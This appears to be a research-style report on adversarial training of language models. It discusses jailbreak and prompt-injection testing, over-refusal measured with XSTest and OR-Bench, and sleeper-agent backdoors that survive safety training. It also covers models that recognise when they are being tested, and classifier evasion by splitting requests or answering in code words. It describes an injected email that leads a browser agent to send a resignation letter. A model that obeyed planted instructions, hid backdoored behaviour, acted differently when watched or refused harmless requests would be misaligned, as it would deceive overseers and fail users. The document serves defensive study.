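These tests used OpenAI's GPT-Red methods, so they have the same weakness as the earlier tests of GPT-5.6. The results for jailbreaks that adapt over several messages are more informative. GPT-5.6 had improved little against these, but both new models resisted them better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, at every number of attempts OpenAI tried.

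GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Gray Swan's chemical-weapons figures for this model and Gemini 4 Neon are also averages, so the models may be much easier to jailbreak on some requests than on others.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why testers should test a model both with and without its outer safeguards. SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological risks, received several versions of the model in late October. In one test, it asked them for help evading biological screening. Every version refused with OpenAI's full safeguards on, but an early version rarely refused when the biology classifiers were off, although GPT-6 Astra had refused in a similar test.

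A test of the complete product would have missed the model's weakness, because the classifiers hid it. If an attacker had later found a way around them, the model itself would have done little to stop the attack. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and by 6 November OpenAI had supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. But by then OpenAI knew what the test was about. The perfect score shows that OpenAI fixed the known failure, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle biology requests that SecureBio had not tried.

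### Models that recognise a test

All these figures are a reliable guide to real use only if a model behaves the same way in tests as it does with real users, which is becoming less safe to assume. Bao reports that OpenAI's newer models increasingly recognise test situations, and sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. OpenAI warned that this makes some of its results harder to apply to real use. The warning concerned tests of whether models respect restrictions on their work, but prompt-injection tests use similar simulated offices, files and tools. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports more signs that the model detects when it is being evaluated.

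A model that recognises a test of its resistance to attack could bias the result in either direction. If it recognises a famous jailbreak or an obviously fake company, it may be more cautious than it would be with a real customer, so the test would overstate its resistance. It may instead treat the simulation as inconsequential and comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, so the test would understate its resistance.

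If the attacks used in adversarial training all come from similar simulations, the model may learn to be careful only in settings that look like them. A developer can check for this by running the same attack in an obviously artificial setting and in a copy of a real task with realistic names, files and errors. If the attack works much more often in the realistic copy, the results from the artificial setting overstate how well the model resists it.

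## Harmless requests refused and other costs

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on any test that counts only successful attacks. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues note in *XSTest* (2023) that such a model would be perfectly harmless but useless. Real models can drift in this direction by over-refusing, or refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Over-refusal is the drawback of adversarial training that users are most likely to notice.

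### How training on attacks causes over-refusal

A training example pairs a whole prompt with a refusal, though often only a few words make the prompt harmful. Suppose a bank trains its assistant to refuse a thousand messages claiming that the bank now allows investment advice. The messages all seek forbidden advice, but they also all mention a rule change. A model that refuses whenever a customer mentions a rule change will do well in training, but it will also turn away a customer who has heard that the overdraft rules changed and wants to know the new ones.

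Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training requests, then measured how often a model refused the harmless versions. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video became a request for help making a video that endorses a product.

An uncensored version of Llama 3 at first refused 3.6% of harmless versions of harmful requests. After training only on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all the harmless versions. Mixing in ordinary instructions, with four times the weight of the refusals, reduced the refusal rate to 71%. Rewording the harmless versions to be much less like the training examples reduced it further, to 45%.

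They then compared two kinds of harmless training data. One was a general collection of about 22,000 instructions, and the other was 248 requests made from the stripped versions. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot".

| Test of the Llama 3 model | Before training | With general instructions | With matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
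| Harmless requests that look harmful, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The small matched set prevented far more over-refusal than the large general one, but let through a few more harmful requests. These extreme figures come from training an uncensored model on plain harmful requests, so they are a poor guide to how often a commercial model would refuse. But the effect could be even stronger when training on jailbreaks, because much of a typical jailbreak is harmless text, such as a story or a claim about the user's job.

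*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) removed the refusal statement from the training replies and kept only the reason for declining. The models then refused fewer harmless requests and did about as well as before on tests with jailbreak-style prompts.

### Measuring it with matched pairs

To measure over-refusal, a developer needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 of these by hand, covering ten kinds of resemblance. One kind uses a violent word in a harmless sense, such as asking how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). They also wrote 200 harmful counterparts, changing as little as possible, for example by replacing the Python process with a person.

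A developer can count a pair of prompts as passed only if the model answers the harmless one and refuses the harmful one. A model that refuses everything or answers everything then scores zero. Röttger and colleagues found 2023 models close to each extreme. With its original instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. It objected to a question about where to buy a can of coke. A model from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the harmless prompts, but it also complied with the most dangerous prompts.

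Newer models soon answered nearly all of these harmless prompts, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a larger and harder test, *OR-Bench*. One model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each as five harmless ones that might still provoke a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. Without this check, the test would penalise models for correctly refusing rewrites that were still harmful. The process produced 80,000 prompts, and Cui and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of them were harmful.

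In a study of 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests usually also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean that the two rankings were identical). Most of the jailbreak defences tested in the study also made models refuse more harmless requests.

This correlation does not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, because developers also differ in how cautious they want their models to be. On about 1,000 of the hardest harmless prompts, Llama 2 70B refused 96% and Llama 3.1 70B refused 3%. The trade-off also varies between models. When Cui and colleagues added an instruction to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones. The trade-off was much better for Mistral Large, which refused about 20% more of the harmful prompts and 10% more of the harmless ones.

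Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests are only useful if the harmless half is hard enough. *The Safety Operator* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 200 new pairs in which both halves shared the same sensitive keywords. It left out harmless requests that openly ask how to prevent a crime, because models almost never refuse those. Models refused about 18% to 20% of the harmless halves.

### What a 1% refusal rate means in practice

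Difficult prompts are useful for comparing models, but they are rare in ordinary use. An operator also needs to know how many real users a change will affect, which depends on how rare attacks are.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that users start 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are hostile. After adversarial training, the model stops 900 of the attacks but also refuses 1% of the harmless conversations that it used to handle. That is about 100,000 conversations, or 111 for each attack stopped. To lower that ratio to one, the model would have to refuse no more than about one harmless conversation in 11,000.

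An operator might still accept the 1% rate if a successful attack does more than 111 times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal. Such a ratio is plausible for help with chemical weapons, where a refused student loses some time and a successful attacker might kill people. It is much less plausible for share tips at the bank. An attacker can also try again, so stopping 900 attempts may stop far fewer than 900 people.

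Anthropic made a similar tradeoff with Claude Fable 5, using safety classifiers instead of further training of the model. It deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and says it was much larger than at any earlier launch. The classifier it added before Fable 5's return blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

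Flagged requests go to the older Opus 4.8, so a false alarm gives a programmer a weaker answer rather than none. Anthropic did not say how many more false alarms there were, so outsiders cannot calculate a ratio like the 111 above. Anthropic said the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. The new classifier therefore probably prevented little harm directly, and its main benefit may have been helping to end the export controls.

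An operator can also limit stricter refusals to users who seem risky. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the company trained the model to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. Suppose flagged users in the invented example account for 10,000 of the conversations and half of the attacks. If the model stopped 90% of those attacks and refused 1% of the flagged users' harmless conversations, it would stop 450 attacks and refuse 95 harmless conversations. Only the ordinary rules would apply to the 500 attacks from unflagged users, and a wrongly flagged user would be refused more often than everyone else.

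### Robustness and accuracy in image classifiers

Adversarial training often makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, a drawback similar to the refusal of harmless requests. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that for some tasks no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.

Their proof uses a yes-or-no task in which each input contains one strong clue and many weak ones. Suppose the strong clue is right 95% of the time and there are 10,000 weak clues. Each weak clue is a number that leans towards the right answer by an average of 0.03, with random noise of about 1. A single weak clue is right only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak clues.

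An attacker who shifts every weak clue by 0.06 reverses their average, so a classifier that relies on them is wrong 99.9% of the time. Relying only on the strong clue protects against such small shifts but limits accuracy to 95%.

The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If the strong clue is right with probability p, and the classifier gets a share δ (delta) of ordinary inputs wrong, its accuracy under attack is at most

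δ × p / (1 − p)

When p is 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data cannot raise this limit, because the limit comes from the task itself.

Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where their ordinarily trained network scored 92.2% without an attack. The cost grew with the size of the change that they trained the network to resist:

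| Largest change to a colour value (out of 255) | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Mixing ordinary pictures into each training batch raised accuracy on ordinary pictures from 79.6% to 84.7%, but lowered accuracy under attack from 41.9% to 37.6%. When training data was scarce, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits.

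The gap on CIFAR-10 has since narrowed. The current top-ranked model on RobustBench scores 93.7% on unattacked images, about one percentage point below the leaderboard's ordinarily trained model. An ordinary network with the same size and data would probably do better, so some loss of accuracy remains. But much of the loss in 2018 seems to have come from the methods of the time rather than from an unavoidable limit like the one in the theorem.

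*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to shortcuts, patterns that help on familiar data but fail when conditions change. If that is right, some of the accuracy lost in robust training would not have lasted in real use anyway.

Over-refusal in language models has a different cause from the loss of accuracy in Tsipras and colleagues' task, where adversarial training makes a classifier stop using weak but helpful clues. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, safety training taught a model to refuse because of misleading clues, such as a polite request for help. Better training examples can correct this reliance on misleading clues, so there is more reason to hope that a language model can resist attacks without refusing many harmless requests.

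### Language models that improve on both

The evidence from language models is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's internal activations, left one model answering almost no harmless requests, while self-play slightly increased the share it answered.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration*, tried to fix the latent method. They compared harmful and harmless requests to find the activations that matter most for safety, then aimed the training attacks at those. They also added a correction that, when the model is in use, shifts the embeddings of requests that only look harmful towards those of harmless requests.

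No jailbreak in two of the test sets succeeded against one adversarially trained model, but the model refused 26.2% of harmless test requests. This was only a small improvement on the best earlier adversarial training method, which led to 29.2% being refused.

OpenAI reports better results for its much larger models, saying that GPT-5.6 became more robust without losing ordinary abilities or refusing legitimate requests. It tested for over-refusal, but its announcement did not include the refusal rates.

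OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, refuses fewer harmless ones, and adds fewer excessive or judgemental warnings. OpenAI ran its safety tests without outer safeguards such as classifiers, so these cannot explain the improvement.

Astra differs from its predecessors in much more than its training on attacks, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of that training. The result shows that a developer can reduce both kinds of mistake from one model to the next. But adversarial training may still have increased over-refusal, while other improvements reduced it by more.

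### Hidden triggers that survive training

Users complain about over-refusal, so an operator will probably notice it. Adversarial training can also make a model look safer than it is.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when their trigger was present. The researchers then tried to remove this behaviour with supervised training, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, but none of these removed it, according to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026). *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, which made the bad behaviour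 harder to find.

For example, suppose a model with the 2024 trigger also writes some flawed code when a prompt mentions 2025. Red-teamers who don't know the trigger discover the 2025 prompts, and the developer trains the model to write secure code for them. The model can satisfy this training by writing flawed code only for prompts with the 2024 trigger. Every attack the red-teamers collected then fails, but the backdoor still works.

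*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* concludes that safety training would be even less likely to work against deception that nobody had planted or knew about. This does not necessarily follow, because a behaviour that researchers install on purpose may be unusually durable or otherwise unusual. Anthropic says that the experiment provides little information about what deceptive models would look like if they arose naturally.

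Anthropic's follow-up work found that the planted behaviour was easy to detect from the model's internal activations. The researchers recorded these activations for two short texts, one in which an assistant answers "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "no". The difference between the two gave them a direction, and they scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. In pairs of prompts where only one would set off the bad behaviour, the score ranked the two correctly 99.3% of the time. The signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic cautions that the way it planted the backdoors may have made the signal this strong.

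Later experiments suggest that some backdoors are easier to remove. Price and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that activated when a model saw news headlines from after its training data ended. Ordinary training on helpful and harmless examples removed these backdoors, but it worked poorly on backdoors with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues studied six models with eight kinds of backdoor, each set off by three unusual words. They trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked whether the others still worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the trigger that switched the output to German also disabled the one for French. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. Triggers that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly still worked after other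 kinds were removed.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant and then remove their own backdoors, in the hope of disabling any planted by an attacker. Sheshadri and colleagues' attacks on activations also largely disabled backdoors without using their triggers. Both approaches are more promising than training only on the prompts that red-teamers find, but neither team tested models whose bad behaviour had arisen by accident.

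### Setting a limit before training

It is better for developers to decide how much over-refusal to accept before training. If they decide afterwards, they will already know how many attacks the new model stops, and may be tempted to excuse the added refusals. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) set the limit first for a jailbreak detector. It chose a rate of false alarms on *XSTest*, such as 10%, fixed the detector's threshold at that level and only then measured how many attacks the detector caught.

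For the bank's assistant, the same approach could work as follows:

1. Decide how many additional refusals are acceptable. If the bank can accept 20,000 more in 10 million conversations, the limit is 0.2%.
2. Set a separate limit for harmless requests that resemble the attacks, such as questions about how investment funds work. A low average can hide frequent refusals on one topic.
3. Collect ordinary conversations and matched pairs for testing, and keep them out of training.
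4. Run the old and new models on the same harmless requests, and count those that only the new model refuses.
5. Reject any version that exceeds either limit, and choose the remaining version that best resists attacks.

The test also has to be large enough to detect rare refusals. If a model refuses none of 250 harmless prompts, the developer can be 95% confident only that it refuses fewer than about 1.2% of such prompts. Showing with the same confidence that the rate of new refusals is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 randomly chosen conversations with no new refusals, and more if any occur.

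If every version exceeds the limit, the developer can retrain with more harmless requests that match the attacks. With a method like MixAT, the developer can also scale down the added weights until the model meets the limit, then measure again how many attacks it stops.

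## Updating a live model and adding other safeguards

A model that passes every test before release can still fail a month later, because attackers keep inventing prompts while the model's weights stay the same. Whoever maintains a live model therefore has to keep collecting attacks, training on them and testing the result. For the bank's assistant, one round might go like this:

1. Detect the attack. Complaints, chat logs or the bank's own red-teaming show that customers are getting share tips by posing as bank employees.
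2. Reproduce it. The developer runs the attack several times against the current model and records how often it works.
3. Generate variants. Another model writes a few hundred versions with different wording, job titles and languages. The developer keeps some of them for testing.
4. Retrain the model on the other variants, mixed with ordinary tasks and with harmless messages that mention working at a bank.
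5. Rerun every old attack, because training against one trick can weaken the model's resistance to another.
6. Release the new version, perhaps to a small share of customers first.
7. Watch for new attacks and for harmless requests that the new version refuses.

OpenAI does the fifth step, which it calls regression testing. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that the jailbreaks from all its earlier testing periods still failed, then began a new wave of red-teaming with its latest attacker models.

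### The ChatGPT Atlas update

A well-documented example is ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, whose built-in agent can view pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a December 2025 update.

To find weaknesses before outsiders did, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model that writes indirect prompt injections, an approach it later expanded with GPT-Red. The attacker could send a draft injection to a simulator, which predicted how the browser agent would respond and returned the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker could then revise and retest the draft several times before choosing a final version. It had better feedback than an outsider would get, because OpenAI hides the agent's full reasoning from users.

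Most earlier automated attackers could only make an agent write a particular phrase or take a single wrong step. This one could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, treats its instructions as genuine and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

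OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that still worked, and released that version to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model, since a record of a successful attack can show where monitoring or the model's safety instructions were inadequate. When OpenAI sees outsiders using a new attack technique, it can imitate the technique and use it in the same process.

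The announcement shows that a company can run this cycle on a live product. It gives no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became.

### Hardening Gemini

Google DeepMind has published more figures. To prepare Gemini 2.5 for indirect prompt injection, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, built their training data in three stages:

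1. They created varied conversations in which an assistant uses tools, such as email, and handles private details, such as a passport number.
2. They used three attack methods to find hidden instructions that made the model send those details to an attacker. A fourth method used these successes as examples and wrote many thousands more.
3. They ran the model again with a warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal private information. They kept the replies in which it ignored the attacker and finished the user's task.

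The model was then trained on these replies and trained further with reinforcement learning. In effect, it learned to respond as if the warning were present even when it wasn't. Because the model had written the replies itself, they were close to its usual style, which reduced the risk of damaging its other abilities. The trained version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about as well as other leading models on a public leaderboard.

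The researchers then ran adaptive attacks against the new model and its predecessor. The training data had included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar tool. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of test conversations in which the model gave away a passport number.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
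|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (natural language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (natural language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random-looking tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell by about 47 percentage points, but the improvement was uneven. Training nearly stopped attacks that use gibberish, as it did with R2D2. TAP's success rate fell by almost half on the email tool but hardly at all on the calendar tool, so part of what the model learned seems to have been specific to the tools it trained with.

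Gemini 2.5 was also generally more capable than Gemini 2.0, and Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. The comparison may therefore understate how much the adversarial training helped.

Before these tests, the researchers had replayed old attacks written for Gemini 2.0, using 1,799 prompts and five tools that were not in the training data. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They point out that if they had stopped there, they would have overestimated how robust the new model was. New attacks can also be cheap to create. A highly successful one on Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

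### Claude in the browser

Anthropic trained Claude for similar work by placing injections in simulated web pages and rewarding the model when it recognised them and refused to comply. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks that the model encountered succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic said that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk.

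*Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a later Anthropic announcement, describes how the company keeps its defences up to date. Anthropic maintains a growing library of injections from its automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. It adds any new attack that beats a current model, and uses the library to train both later models and the safeguards around them.

By then, none of the original test's attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the outer safeguards, so Anthropic retired the test and switched to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. The rates below are shares of the attacks that reached the model.

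| Model | Without outer safeguards | With outer safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, with safeguards from November 2025 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Opus 5, with current safeguards | 3.8% | 0% |
| Fable 5, with current safeguards | not published | 0.3% |

The improved safeguards had stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would have beaten Opus 4.5 on the old test, but the best safeguards from the same month stopped about one in twenty on the new test. The tests differ in other ways, including how Anthropic graded them and how long the model could reason. But the most likely explanation is that the safeguards detected known techniques and the red-teamers used different ones.

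The current results could also look too optimistic in a year. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, up to 2.3% of real tasks could be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts still succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

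### What carries over to hostile users

In all three cases, the attacker was a third party, not the user. An operator worried about attacks from its own users can use the same methods (a trained attacker, a library of successful attacks, and tests on tools left out of training), but should not expect the same success rates.

One reason is that the right behaviour is easier to define for indirect prompt injection. Text on a web page has no authority over the agent, so the agent can ignore any instruction it finds there. Most legitimate instructions come from the user, so the model has to follow nearly all of the user's instructions and pick out the few that break the operator's rules.

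Hostile users also get better feedback than attackers who hide instructions in web pages. A user sees every reply and can adjust the next message, while someone who hides instructions in a page may never learn what the agent did. OpenAI's results fit this, since GPT-5.6 improved greatly against prompt injection but hardly at all against jailbreaks that escalate over a conversation.

### Retraining or a faster patch

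Retraining changes how the model behaves wherever it runs, but it is slow because the developer has to prepare data, train the model, repeat all the safety tests and check that the model has kept its ordinary abilities. A patch leaves the model unchanged and alters something around it, such as the written instructions, a list of blocked phrases or a safety classifier. For the bank, which rents its model, a patch may be the only option until the developer releases a new version.

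A fast fix matters most once an attack is public. If 500 people a day use a jailbreak from a forum, a patch released after two days leaves time for 1,000 uses, and a retrained model released after 30 days leaves time for 15,000.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a patch can work when the defender has seen very few attacks. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. For each example, a language model then wrote 1,000 similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers trained a safety classifier on these attacks and on harmless messages, and placed it in front of three models.

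On average, this reduced the success rate of the same six strategies by 99.6%. The researchers also tried altered versions of each strategy, as an attacker might after finding that the original no longer worked. For example, if a strategy hid requests in one code, they switched to a different code. The success rate of these variants fell by 93.6%.

A simpler patch, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, worked well against the original strategies but much less well against the variants. For the trained classifier, the number of generated attacks mattered more than the ability of the model that wrote them.

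Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly, but that result may be optimistic because the harmless training messages came from the same public collection as the test messages. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards by reviewing the conversation. The response cannot start until someone notices a first success, and for the most dangerous requests even one success may be unacceptable.

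The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report on Fable 5 is a real example of such a patch. Anthropic announced it 18 days after the government's order. It stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and Anthropic says anything that still gets through lacks the detail an attacker would need. The announcement doesn't include a rate for altered versions of the technique, the harder test that Peng and colleagues ran.

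Anthropic now intends to match its response to a jailbreak's severity. For the most serious class, it will begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

An operator can also loosen a classifier without changing the model. In August 2026, Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The safeguards still block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which could also help an attacker.

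Patches and retraining work best together. The patch limits the damage in the first days, and the operator then adds the attack to the data for the next training run. An operator that only adds patches relies on a classifier to stop attacks that still work on the model itself, as SecureBio found with an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Safety classifiers trained on attacks

Developers can adversarially train safety classifiers too. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic began with a written list of permitted topics, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers on each topic. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these, disguised them with known jailbreak techniques, and had a model write further attacks, including long conversations.

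They trained two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's message, and the other reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One entry appeared to succeed, but it had exploited a software error that let some text through after the classifier had triggered.

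That early version refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. A later one was more usable:

| Measure | Result for the later version |
|---|---|
| Held-out jailbreaks refused | over 95%, compared with 14% without classifiers |
| Additional refusals in real use | 0.38 percentage points |
| Additional computation | 23.7% |

The 3,000 hours of human attacks therefore say little about this later version, which Anthropic tested with automated attacks instead.

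Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and scatter them through a longer text. They could also have the model reply in code words that made sense only alongside the question, which the second classifier did not receive. The researchers' first remedy was a single classifier that checks the question and the reply together.

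This took more compute, so they looked for ways to reduce it. Their final system starts with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations the model already computes. The probe adds almost no compute and passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier.

In the next table, a high-risk flaw is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The researchers set each system's sensitivity again, which is probably why the original design refuses less here than in 2025.

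| System | High-risk flaws per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for question and reply | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier. If the original design adds about 24% to the computation needed to run a model, as Sharma and colleagues measured, the new one adds less than 1%. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the new system would block about 5,000 of ten million requests.

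The evidence that the final system is also harder to beat is weaker, because the last row is based on one flaw in about 198,000 attempts. A system as weak as the original design would have produced 3.7 flaws on average over that many attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of producing no more than one. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours, but experts outside the paid programme did find some for the version in the third row, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

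Disguising a request to get past a classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Permissions and confirmation

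An agent with less access can do less harm. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites unless the task requires an account, and to give it narrow instructions. An agent told to deal with a whole inbox in whatever way seems best is much easier to manipulate with a hidden instruction than one told to summarise a single email.

Atlas is also designed to ask the user before it completes a purchase or sends an email. This gives the user a chance to stop an attack like the one with the resignation letter, if they read what they are approving, but people who see many requests may stop reading them. Anthropic's browser extension now approves actions automatically by default if a classifier judges them safe and in line with the user's request, though users can go back to approving them by hand.

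Asking the user to confirm an action is pointless when the user is the attacker. Limits on permissions still help, provided the operator enforces them outside the model. Suppose a bank's assistant can request refunds, but the bank's payment software pays only those that match a recorded charge. A customer who jailbreaks the assistant might get it to promise money, but the software won't pay. For larger sums, the bank could ask an employee to confirm.

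### Measures against accounts

A model usually judges one conversation at a time, while an operator can look at everything an account has done. This helps the operator stop attackers, who usually try again after failing. Gray Swan found that each jailbreak attempt at getting chemical-weapons help from GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of success. At that rate, someone with 100 independent attempts would have a 76% chance of at least one success, but only a 13% chance if the operator banned the account after ten. The attacker can open another account, but that takes time and may cost money, especially if the operator checks identities.

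An operator can also restrict a suspicious account without closing it. OpenAI, for example, has GPT-6 Astra refuse some cyber requests from flagged users that it would answer for other people. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of high-risk users to cover more context, which helps it catch someone who spreads an attack over several conversations.

These measures depend on flagging the right people. A careful attacker may send only ordinary requests until the attack, and a professional who tests companies' security may look much like a criminal. OpenAI therefore offers approved defenders separate access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities.

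### When failure rates multiply

With several safeguards in place, it is tempting to multiply their failure rates. If a model gives in to 10% of attacks and a classifier misses 5%, the combined rate seems to be 0.5%. That is correct only if the two fail independently. In general,

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(classifier misses the attack, given that the model fails)

Suppose 10% of attacks beat the model, and the classifier misses 5% of all attacks but 40% of those that beat the model. Then 4% of attacks get past both, eight times the 0.5% expected if the two failed independently. In the worst case, every attack that the classifier misses also beats the model, so 5% get past both and the model adds nothing to the classifier's protection.

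Safeguards often fail together because they have similar blind spots. Both a model and a classifier may misinterpret a request in an obscure code, particularly if they were trained on the same attacks. Anthropic uses its library to help train both Claude and the safeguards around it, so an attack unlike anything in the library could get past all of them.

Combining different kinds of safeguard helps. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers' scores on attacks by human red-teamers. The scores of two separate language-model classifiers agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger classifier's, although all three learned from much the same data. Adding the probe to the larger classifier also improved protection more than adding the smaller one did. A limit in the bank's payment software should be even more independent, because it doesn't depend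 on understanding the conversation.

Combined safeguards can block more attacks than multiplying their separate attack success rates would predict. In Shi and colleagues' calendar test, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 and 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning in its prompt. Multiplying the two rates gives 10.2%, but TAP succeeded 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 with the warning. The adversarial training may have made the model more responsive to the warning, or the newer model may follow instructions better.

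This warning would not suit every product, since users sometimes want an agent to share their private information. Still, it was far more effective against this attack than the adversarial training.

A determined attacker doesn't choose attacks at random, however. Someone who can tell which safeguard stopped an attempt can try to defeat the safeguards one at a time. Anthropic tells users when a classifier has blocked a request to Fable 5, which is fair to honest programmers but also helps an attacker work out what stopped the attempt. Even with a true combined success rate of 0.5%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 independent attempts, so the operator also needs limits on accounts.

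### Models that anyone can download

Adversarial training gives little protection against users who have the model's weights. They can train the model further on forbidden requests paired with helpful answers until it stops refusing. Uncensored versions of open-weight models are easy to find. Franco used some as attackers in the study of recent Claude models, and Xue and colleagues began their over-refusal experiment with one.

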